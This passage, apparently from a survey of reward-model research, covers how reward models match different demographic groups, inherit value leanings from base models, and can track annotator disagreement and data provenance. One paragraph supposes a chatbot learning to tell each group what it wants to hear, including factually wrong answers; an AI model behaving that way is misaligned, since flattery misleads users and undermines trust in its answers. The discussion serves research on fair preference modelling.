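
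match = 1 − 0.56 / 3 = 0.81

Elle averages this over all the questions. For choices without an order, it uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores how far apart the choices are.

The match depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If all four scores doubled, the model would rank the choices as before, but its match would fall to 0.78 for nurses and 0.85 for drivers. A model that gave every choice the same score would match both groups at 0.90, which is higher than the original model's match for nurses, even though it would not rank the choices at all.

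Real reward models score on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored the same one-word answers with ten public reward models. The variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 for one model to about 12 for another.

### Which groups match best

Elle tested seven open reward models in 2024. Three came from the OpenAssistant project, and another was UltraRM, from the makers of UltraFeedback. The main survey source was OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by 60 groups. Elle also used the choices of PRISM's participants.

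On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group. Elle suggests that more capable models might match people better overall, but a model with flatter scores could also get a higher match, as in the example.

The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means that two models put all the groups in the same order. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

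Elle takes this as evidence of a shared bias, since models with independent preferences should give every group a similar average rank. But any model with fairly flat scores will be closer to a group whose answers are evenly spread than to one whose members mostly agree. People with strong political or religious commitments probably agree with one another more than others do. The consistent order could therefore partly reflect how divided each group is, whichever opinions the models favor. Ranking the groups by their match with a model that scores every choice equally would show how much of the order this explains.

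Agreement between models also varied by trait. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. On PRISM, correlations within individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, so the evidence for a common order is weaker there.

Prompting a reward model to represent a particular group barely helped it match that group's views. Elle tried three kinds of prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. The effects were small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and in most cases the model matched the target group better without the prompt. Preference data rarely includes information about who is asking, so training does little to teach a reward model to use it.

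### Choices in real conversations

Survey answer options are short and similar in form, but answers in a conversation differ in length, layout and accuracy, and these features can outweigh any opinions the answers contain. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models with the choices PRISM's participants made in their own conversations.

They tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each group, they measured how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant, then took the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups. The table shows the range of gaps across the nine models, with significance at the 5% level:

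| Trait | Gap in agreement (points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |

The largest gaps call for the most caution because traits with many small groups produce wide gaps by chance, and the study divides people into ten religious categories but only three genders. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a 10.1-point gap between religious groups wasn't statistically significant. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group may match poorly because its members asked about harder or more divisive subjects, or because they saw answers that were nearly equal in quality.

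The gaps can still matter beyond these nine models, because developers have used two of them, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to label or filter the training data of later models.

Li and colleagues also tested opinions more directly by asking GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group and comparing the average rewards. Non-religious perspectives averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.90 margin corresponds to a 71% chance of preferring the non-religious answer. Perspectives from the United States averaged −5.30 and those from Latin America and the Caribbean −6.10. Averages varied less by age, from −5.37 to −5.64. These scores are for GPT-4o's imitations of each group, which may be caricatures, so they don't establish how the reward model would score something a Buddhist actually wrote.

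The researchers attribute the disparities to uneven recruitment of annotators and to the greater use of chatbots in richer regions. That is plausible, but they didn't trace the annotators behind the nine models.

They also tried to reduce the disparities by training two reward models to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a Gemma model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a Llama model. The models' average scores across four benchmark categories also fell, by 4.6 and 8.6 points respectively. The gap narrowed partly because the models agreed slightly less with some groups they had matched well before.

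Neither study tested whether a group's match on a survey predicts its match in conversation. Elle's models matched less educated Americans unusually well on survey questions, but education made a significant difference for only two of the nine models in PRISM conversations. The studies used different reward models and populations, so this only weakly suggests that the two measures can differ.

There is also reason to expect a weak link. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the stance of answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in length, tone or writing style. Training on such pairs teaches a reward model a lot about how to answer but little about which side to take. Its scores for opinions about immigration therefore have to draw on something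 else, and the base model is an obvious candidate.

### Scoring every word

To see how much reward models differ, Christian and colleagues had each one score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

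Two reward models from the same developer produced noticeably different word rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

Christian and colleagues then compared all ten models with people, using 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users of the website EloEverything. The site shows visitors two items taken from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. The reward models scored the same items. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the voters, and 0.55 between two models. If we ignore ties, a typical model put a random pair of items in the voters' order about 65% of the time, while two models agreed about 78% of the time.

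The voters aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but some differences are hard to dismiss. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the voters and 6,591st on average among the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may explain the gap. If words for identity groups often appear in hateful answers that annotators reject, a reward model can learn to penalize the words themselves. In that case, the low score would reflect annotators' objections to racism rather than a low opinion of Black people.

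### Llama and Gemma

A difference between two models could be due to chance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of base model alone explained 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten models ranked tokens. This figure overstates the evidence that the base model has a separate effect, because models with similar positions on RewardBench also produced similar rankings. In the 2025 analysis that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.69 for RewardBench position and 0.05 for the base model.

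The 2026 study therefore looked for specific values. Psychologists often distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals, from communion, which concerns relationships. An existing dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "love" and "friends" for communion. The researchers used the same ten models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, to score these words as answers to 54 prompts.

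When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When prompted for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Familiarity alone does not explain the reversal, because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them highly for both prompts. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

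Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both groups of models, but by a smaller margin for the Llama-based models. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

Another comparison used a dictionary of moral terms. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words' familiarity to each base model more than a moral preference.

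### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit these leanings, the base models should already show them. Christian, Thompson and their coauthors checked how likely Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 were to produce each agency or communion noun as an answer. They found the same contrast in both the instruction-tuned models and the pretrained models they were built from.

They also compared the two base models across the whole vocabulary. As with DPO's implicit reward, one can use the probabilities that two models give to each answer to calculate the reward that would turn one model into the other:

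implied reward = constant × log(probability under model 2 / probability under model 1) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The raw ratio gives too much weight to answers that neither model would write. If model 1 gives "freedom" a 1% chance and model 2 gives it 40%, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.7. For a meaningless fragment with probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a million, the logarithm is 9.2. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.76 for "freedom" and almost zero for the fragment. As a check, they trained Gemma to favor ten words about authority, and this measure recovered all ten.

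With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs, using Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger.

### Training on the same preferences

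Public reward models differ in their training as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same data and settings for both. The data was either about 77,000 pairs from a later version of the Skywork set or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which doesn't overlap with the Skywork set.

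On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. The Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", so the preference data was evidently moving the two models closer together. But the ranks of both kinds of words stabilized about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

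The amount of data mattered more than the choice of dataset, which had little effect. On Unified Feedback, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, which is more than the whole Skywork set contains.

Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, favored communion words more strongly than the Gemma-based ones did. Their gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow at all during training on the Skywork data, and it remained even after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

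Two public reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings. So we can't conclude from these models that ordinary training on that many pairs would leave such a gap.

The evidence is also limited because one-word answers differ greatly from advice about a job offer, although a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens in the 2025 study found similar patterns. The controlled runs measured only agency and communion, in models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and tracked the answers to a single question. They also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Training the whole network might remove more of the gap, or larger models might retain more of it.

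Other preference data could still make a difference, even though these two datasets gave similar results. Both are general collections, and neither was designed to contrast agency with communion. A dataset in which people repeatedly chose between independence and family ties might move the scores much faster.

### When preference data can change a stance

Bhatia and colleagues tested something close to this with language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on examples of instructions and answers, then on preference pairs, and tracked the models' stances on subjects from PRISM.

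The first stage had a large effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. A reward model that starts from an instruction-tuned model can therefore carry the stances of the people or models that wrote the example answers.

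Further training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed the stances less. The researchers call the change minimal to none, but this understates some of their results. On climate change, UltraFeedback training raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points with reinforcement learning and 27 points with another preference method, SimPO.

The researchers then created 9,453 prompts, each with two answers that took opposite sides of an issue. Training on these pairs with DPO produced much larger shifts toward the chosen stance, especially when the model already leaned that way. Reinforcement learning with a reward model barely moved the Llama model's stance on immigration. This was partly because of the usual limit on how far training may move the language model, since a looser limit allowed more movement, so the small shift doesn't show that the reward model failed to learn the stance.

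When both answers in a pair take the same political side, the labels carry little information about the annotators' politics, even if the annotator pool is perfectly representative. For a reward model trained on such pairs, a match with some group's survey answers is therefore weak evidence about who supplied the labels.

Annotators still influence many other things. Li and colleagues compared two reward models with the same base model but different preference data, and found a 14.9-point gap in agreement between religious groups for one and a 9.9-point gap for the other. If nothing else in their training differed, the preference data caused the difference between those gaps. Attributing a match with a particular group to the annotators also requires knowing how well the base model matched that group before preference training. A new reward model's scoring layer usually starts out random,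 so that baseline has to come from the probabilities the base model gives to the survey answers.

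## Can a reward model keep its sources apart?

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't show that the sources disagreed about the answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to track disagreement, which differ mainly in the data they need beyond the preference pairs. Some work with anonymous labels, while others need a record of who gave each label, the labeling instruction, or the time the annotator took.

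### A spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method that works with anonymous labels. In distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each answer. The simpler version gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s, and treats its utility as a draw from a normal distribution. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log Φ( (m(chosen) − m(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

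where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Training can fit a divided vote either by moving the means closer together or by widening the spreads. A second version, the categorical one, gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values.

The spreads also provide a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = (variance of the means across answers) / (variance of the means + average of s²)

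If r² is 1, the answer alone determines its utility. Otherwise, 1 − r² is the share of the variance in utility that the model assigns to hidden context. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two merged. The lower value for the merged labels reveals the conflict between the two instructions, even though the model never received the instruction behind each label.

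The level of r² is harder to interpret than the drop. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. Its 0.53 was for the harmlessness labels alone, but the simpler version gave the same value for the merged data. A developer who has only a merged dataset therefore can't tell from an r² of 0.53 whether its sources conflict.

The spreads can also change which answer wins. One test prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the compliant answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The compliant answer wins on the means. But a cautious developer could score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is −2.7 for the compliant answer and −0.2 for the refusal, so the refusal wins.

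Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on pairs of harmful and safe answers to jailbreak prompts, using models trained on the merged HH-RLHF data:

| Model and scoring rule | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
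| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a spread did not by itself make the models safer, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when scored by the mean. With the penalty, the categorical version chose the harmful answer about half as often as the ordinary model, but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness.

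The penalty applies to every contested answer, whatever the dispute is about. A joke that half of the annotators love and half dislike loses points just as a harmful answer does. The developer has to choose the percentile, which determines how much disagreement an answer can cause before a blander one scores higher.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

Preference pairs alone don't determine the spreads. If we double every mean and every standard deviation, the fraction in the loss stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. We also can't tell from a single vote share which of two answers is contested. If 69% prefer answer A, the means could be 1 apart with a combined spread of 2, and that spread could come entirely from A or entirely from B.

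Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this problem with two extra labels per answer. Each label records whether the answer's utility exceeds a fixed threshold, much like asking whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. With thresholds t₁ and t₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of judgments above each threshold. Then

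s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s · z₁

For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of judgments put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% still put it above 1, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with several votes per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. Adding a spread without the anchor labels made little difference. With the anchors, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. The HelpSteer3 models gained 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 on PPE-P.

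The RewardBench gain is hard to interpret because the anchor labels came from a DeepSeek model acting as a judge or, in another variant, from a Skywork reward model. The Bradley-Terry models didn't receive these labels, so the gain may come from learning a stronger model's judgments and not from a better estimate of disagreement. The theory also assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same varied utilities as the preferences, but a single AI judge can't represent how far people differ. Asking several people whether each answer is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, would fit the theory better.

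### A reward for each annotator

If the data records who gave each label, a reward model can learn what each person wants. Training a separate model per person would take far too much data, since many annotators supply only a few dozen comparisons. Low-rank methods assume that people's tastes are different blends of a few shared ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, put this into practice in four steps:

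1. Take a pretrained reward model and replace its single output with B outputs, called the reward basis.
2. Give each annotator B weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The annotator's personal reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the B outputs.
3. Train the outputs and the weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss, using each annotator's own weights for that annotator's labels.
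4. For a new user, keep the outputs fixed and fit only the B weights to a few of the user's choices.

In the earlier example about boiling an egg, suppose one output rewards brevity and another rewards detail. The six-word answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and the essay on the history of breakfast scores 0 and 1. An annotator with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail gives the short answer a reward of 1.6 and the essay 0.2, and so has an 80% chance of choosing the short answer. With the weights reversed, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the chance falls to 40%. If a new user picks the short answer in three of four such comparisons, the best-fitting margin between the rewards is log 3, or 1.10, which requires a weight of 0.7 on brevity.

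The third step also changes how much influence each annotator has. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each annotator before summing across annotators, so someone with 1,000 comparisons counts no more than someone with 20. In ordinary merged training, the first person would have 50 times the influence of the second. A builder who knows only which dataset each record came from could apply the same scheme to datasets, giving each its own weights.

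Bose and colleagues report more accurate preference predictions on several datasets, including for users who weren't in the training data. A related method, *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), shares some of the model's added parameters among users and gives each user a separate matrix for the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing low-rank methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and not measuring how uncertain those estimates are. For example, a weight of 0.7 estimated from only four choices about eggs is very uncertain.

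Personal rewards don't settle which answer to give when everyone must receive the same one. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes having a jury of personal reward models vote on the candidate answers. To test this, Freedman simulated annotators with values typical of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, described by six moral dimensions fixed in advance. The fitted rewards ranked 86–91% of answer pairs the same way as the simulated annotators' true rewards. This task is easier than the one in *LoRe* because the model didn't have to discover the dimensions.

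The voting rule then affected the outcome. On a question about gender equality, juries of 30 drawn from all three centuries most often chose one answer under plurality voting and instant runoff, but another under Borda count and the Copeland rule. For juries from a single century, the most frequent answer was the same under all four rules in seven of nine cases, compared with one of three for mixed juries. Separating the annotators makes the voting rule an explicit choice, and that choice matters most when jurors disagree.

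### Rewards for groups

Developers can also train one reward model per group, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. Its analysis shows that a single shared reward model's error for a group depends on how unusual the group's preferences are and how much weight the group has in the data.

*SharedRep-RLHF* finds that max-min training also performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, probably because that group's reward model has little data. The paper's method therefore learns traits that the groups share, and the paper reports win rates up to 20% higher than those of *MaxMin-RLHF*.

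Protecting the worst-off group is difficult for a more basic reason. Preference labels determine only differences between rewards, so each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Suppose group 1 scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and group 2 scores them at 0 and 1. If we add 5 to both of group 2's scores, group 1 is worse off under either answer, and max-min picks A. If we subtract 5 instead, group 2 is worse off under either answer, and max-min picks B. Both versions fit the labels equally well.

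*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this ambiguity. Developers can still use max-min if they put the groups' rewards on a common scale, but their choice of scale then affects which group the method protects.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* introduces a method that avoids comparing scores between groups. It learns a policy without a reward model, for one prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. The developer names the groups in advance, and a person can belong to several. The algorithm keeps answer probabilities for each group and chooses each user's answers using a blend of the probabilities for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the probabilities and the influence of every group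 the user belongs to.

Given enough data, this policy keeps every named group's distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by what users get) within the same worst-case limit that Nash learning from human feedback achieves for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest. If the smallest group has 1% of users, the policy therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if that group had 10%.

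One test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person, based on that person's ratings, and the researchers measured utility from the ratings of people held out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and by knowledge of coffee. A second test used ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in each run, where lower is better:

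| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, both methods that ignored groups did worse for their worst-off group than random choice did. They raised the population's average utility by lowering it for several groups. These comparisons don't measure the gain over a Bradley-Terry reward model. A list of four coffees is also much simpler than the range of answers a chatbot can write. The guarantee covers only the groups that someone has specified, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

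### Writing the context into the input

A developer who knows why annotators disagreed can give the reward model that information as text. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) add a description of the context to the prompt, such as "be scientific" or "explain like I'm five". They show that the error in predicting a preference is at most the model's error when given the right context plus the change in its prediction when given the wrong one. If the model judges well in a known context, the remaining task is to find out which context applies.

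GPT-4 Turbo generated over 20,000 training and test examples in which the preferred response depends on a stated criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors the essay with nutritional facts, and another favors the essay about the food industry. An ordinary reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral chose the preferred response 51.0% of the time without the criterion and 86.7% with it. After further training on such examples, it reached 98.5%.

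The gains were smaller on established datasets. For RewardBench and a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the researchers wrote one context for each part of the data, which is close to telling the model which labeling instruction applied. Adding these contexts raised the ordinary model's accuracy by about 1.5 points and the specially trained model's by about 3.

On votes from LMArena, the specially trained model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two answers. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the winner.

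Reward models may also ignore the context. When the instructions asked for nonsense and random ratings, the ordinary Mistral model still agreed with the original LMArena votes 66.7% of the time (50% would have been ideal). Special training lowered this to 53.5%. Elle's finding that describing a group in the prompt barely helped may therefore be due more to how existing reward models were trained than to a limit of the approach.

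Context can also describe a person. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 label the test pairs as each user would. The specially trained model agreed with these labels 52.8% of the time without a profile and 80.3% with the true one. With a profile that GPT-4 inferred from examples of the user's choices, agreement was 63.7% for two examples and 76.2% for 32. Real people may be harder to summarize than these synthetic users.

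Developers who train a reward model on mixed sources could add each source's labeling instruction to its records. The two halves of HH-RLHF would then no longer contradict each other, because one would come with the instruction "judge harmlessness" and the other with "judge helpfulness". But someone would still have to decide which instruction to use when scoring responses to a new user's request.

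### The time people take to choose

Average utility can't be recovered from an anonymous crowd's labels because they don't record how much each person cares. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests also recording how long each choice takes. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold b in favor of one of them. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the first option's utility minus the second's, so it tends to favor the better option. If we ignore response time, the chance of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry model again.

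Decision time adds information about v. With a threshold of 1, a decision takes 0.76 time units on average when the utilities differ by 1, and 0.05 when they differ by 20. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students would choose about 15 times faster than the others, and their speed would show how much the grant matters to them.

The estimator averages the choices after giving each one a sign for the option chosen and a weight based on response time, with very fast choices getting the largest weights. The threshold estimate comes mainly from the fastest responses. If the model holds and everyone has the same threshold, the result converges to the true average difference in utility, even with one choice per anonymous person. When utilities depend on known features of the options, the distortion falls to 1.

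In simulations, adding data eventually stopped improving the Bradley-Terry estimate but kept reducing the error of the response-time estimate. The team also tested both methods on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences, on a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The response-time method scored about 0.998, but the Bradley-Terry model's score of 0.993 to 0.994 left little room for improvement.

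Nobody has shown that this method works for chatbot answers, and standard preference datasets don't record response times. A 356-word answer takes longer to read than a 53-word one, whichever the annotator prefers, so the method would have to separate reading time from deciding time. The researchers discuss adjustments for this. Workers who click through without reading are a worse problem, because the method gives the largest weights to the fastest choices. It would also underestimate how much cautious people care, because their higher decision threshold makes them slower to choose.

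### What an average reward requires

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a developer must know about annotators to learn the average reward across types of people. The answer depends on what the data records:

| What the data records | What a developer can learn |
|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | Not even how the average reward ranks the answers |
| Pairs of labels from the same person | An approximate correction for disagreement |
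| A label from every type of person on every pair | The best policy for the average reward, using only unanimous pairs |
| Enough labels to train a reward model for each type | The average reward, using all the labels |

The second row requires very little information. Disagreement pulls a vote share toward 50%, so ordinary training tends to underestimate the average margin. To correct for this, a developer needs to know how much the reward difference varies between people. They can work this out from the chance that one person would make the same choice twice, as with the repeated questions discussed earlier.

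Shirali and colleagues estimate how likely a person is to choose the same answer if asked the same question twice, without having to ask anyone twice. They train a model on two different comparisons by the same person, then use it to make the estimate. In a simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favored compromise answers, while a version corrected with this estimate moved toward the answers with the highest average reward.

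If every type labels every pair, a reward model can learn the exact average. Suppose there are two types, and the reward difference between A and B is 3 for one and −1 for the other, so the average is 1. Both types pick A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both pick B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The ratio of these probabilities is 7.4, or e², and the exponent, 2, is the sum of the two reward differences. Dividing it by the number of types gives the average, 1.

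The method discards the 71% of pairs in this example that have split votes. With ten types of people who are each equally likely to pick either answer, only one pair in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly, as DPO's does, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding these pairs, but requires more training and storage.

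One test of the unanimous-pairs method used HH-RLHF prompts and answers, with three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 93.9% for the unanimous-pairs method. To get unanimous labels, the researchers drew new votes from the three types on each pair until all of them agreed, and real annotators would have to be paid for each vote.

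Averaging people's utilities also requires a common unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit comes from how consistently people choose, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one with the same amount at stake. Shirali and colleagues treat the average as the natural default but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### The case for one shared reward

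A single reward model is simpler to train, store and test than a separate one for every group. It also works when the developer doesn't know who the user is, which Shirali and colleagues give as one reason to want a single policy. Using a separate reward model for each group requires knowing the user's group when the chatbot answers, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot their religion or income.

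A shared reward model also makes better use of scarce data. Most people want direct, on-topic answers, and a shared model can learn this from everyone's labels. Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with fewer examples and may bring little benefit. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people within the same demographic group often disagreed about toxicity, so a group's reward model would still mispredict many members' judgments.

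Separate rewards can also lead a chatbot to tell each group what it wants to hear. Two of the six answers in the test about the sky were factually wrong, and the simulated users rarely liked them best. But if one group had preferred a wrong answer, the groupwise method would have learned to give that group the wrong answer, because it measures success by the group's own ratings. Shirali and colleagues argue that a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual preferences.

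This argument is strong for facts but much weaker for taste. Getting prose instead of a list doesn't mislead anyone, and Movva and colleagues improved their predictions by adjusting only that preference for each annotator. A developer could personalize length and format in the same way while keeping one shared standard for accuracy and safety. Cases like the Pell Grant are difficult because users need different information and a shared reward favors whatever the majority wants to read.

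## What is documented about where preference data comes from?

Methods for keeping sources apart only work if somebody kept the right records. The provenance of a preference pair is the record of where its prompt, answers and label came from and what people later changed. Seven items would cover most of what a developer needs:

| Item | What it allows | How open datasets handle it |
|---|---|---|
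| Source of each pair | Reweighting or removing one source | The 2024 Skywork set has a field for it |
| Annotator identifier | Learning what one person wants | PRISM and Community Alignment have one; HH-RLHF doesn't |
| Instructions | Telling two standards apart | Community Alignment told annotators to use their own opinion; LMArena has no rubric |
| Votes on each pair | Telling a close vote from a clear one | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first came out with combined labels only |
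| AI judge and its prompt | Repeating an AI judgment | UltraFeedback names GPT-4 and publishes the rubric |
| Later edits | Undoing a filter or correction | The Skywork set has a second, corrected version |
| License | Knowing who may use the pair | HelpSteer2 permits commercial use |

A developer could use the source field in the Skywork set to train a reward model without the pairs that ArmoRM labeled. But the field gives only the name of a dataset, such as "helpsteer2", and doesn't identify the people who rated the answers. Licenses also vary within a mixture, because preferences distilled from proprietary models such as GPT-4 can carry restrictions on commercial use that HelpSteer2 doesn't have.

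Some pairs have no labeler to record. Ai2, the nonprofit lab that built the Tulu 3 mixture, made part of it by changing the constraints in existing prompts and generating rejected answers for the changed versions. For example, if the original prompt asks for three sentences, the rejected answer might be written for a version that asks for five. A useful record of such a pair would state the rule that produced the label.

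### What researchers report about annotators

The best evidence on how well researchers document their annotators covers language research in general. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues between 2018 and 2025. Only 353 of the tasks (13%) are comparisons or preference judgments. The others include labeling hate speech and rating translations.

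The team defined 26 details that a paper might report, and coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the final human coding of those tasks 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders agreed with each other (79.2%), so the team used it to read the remaining papers. Each task then got a score:

reporting score = details reported / details that apply to the task

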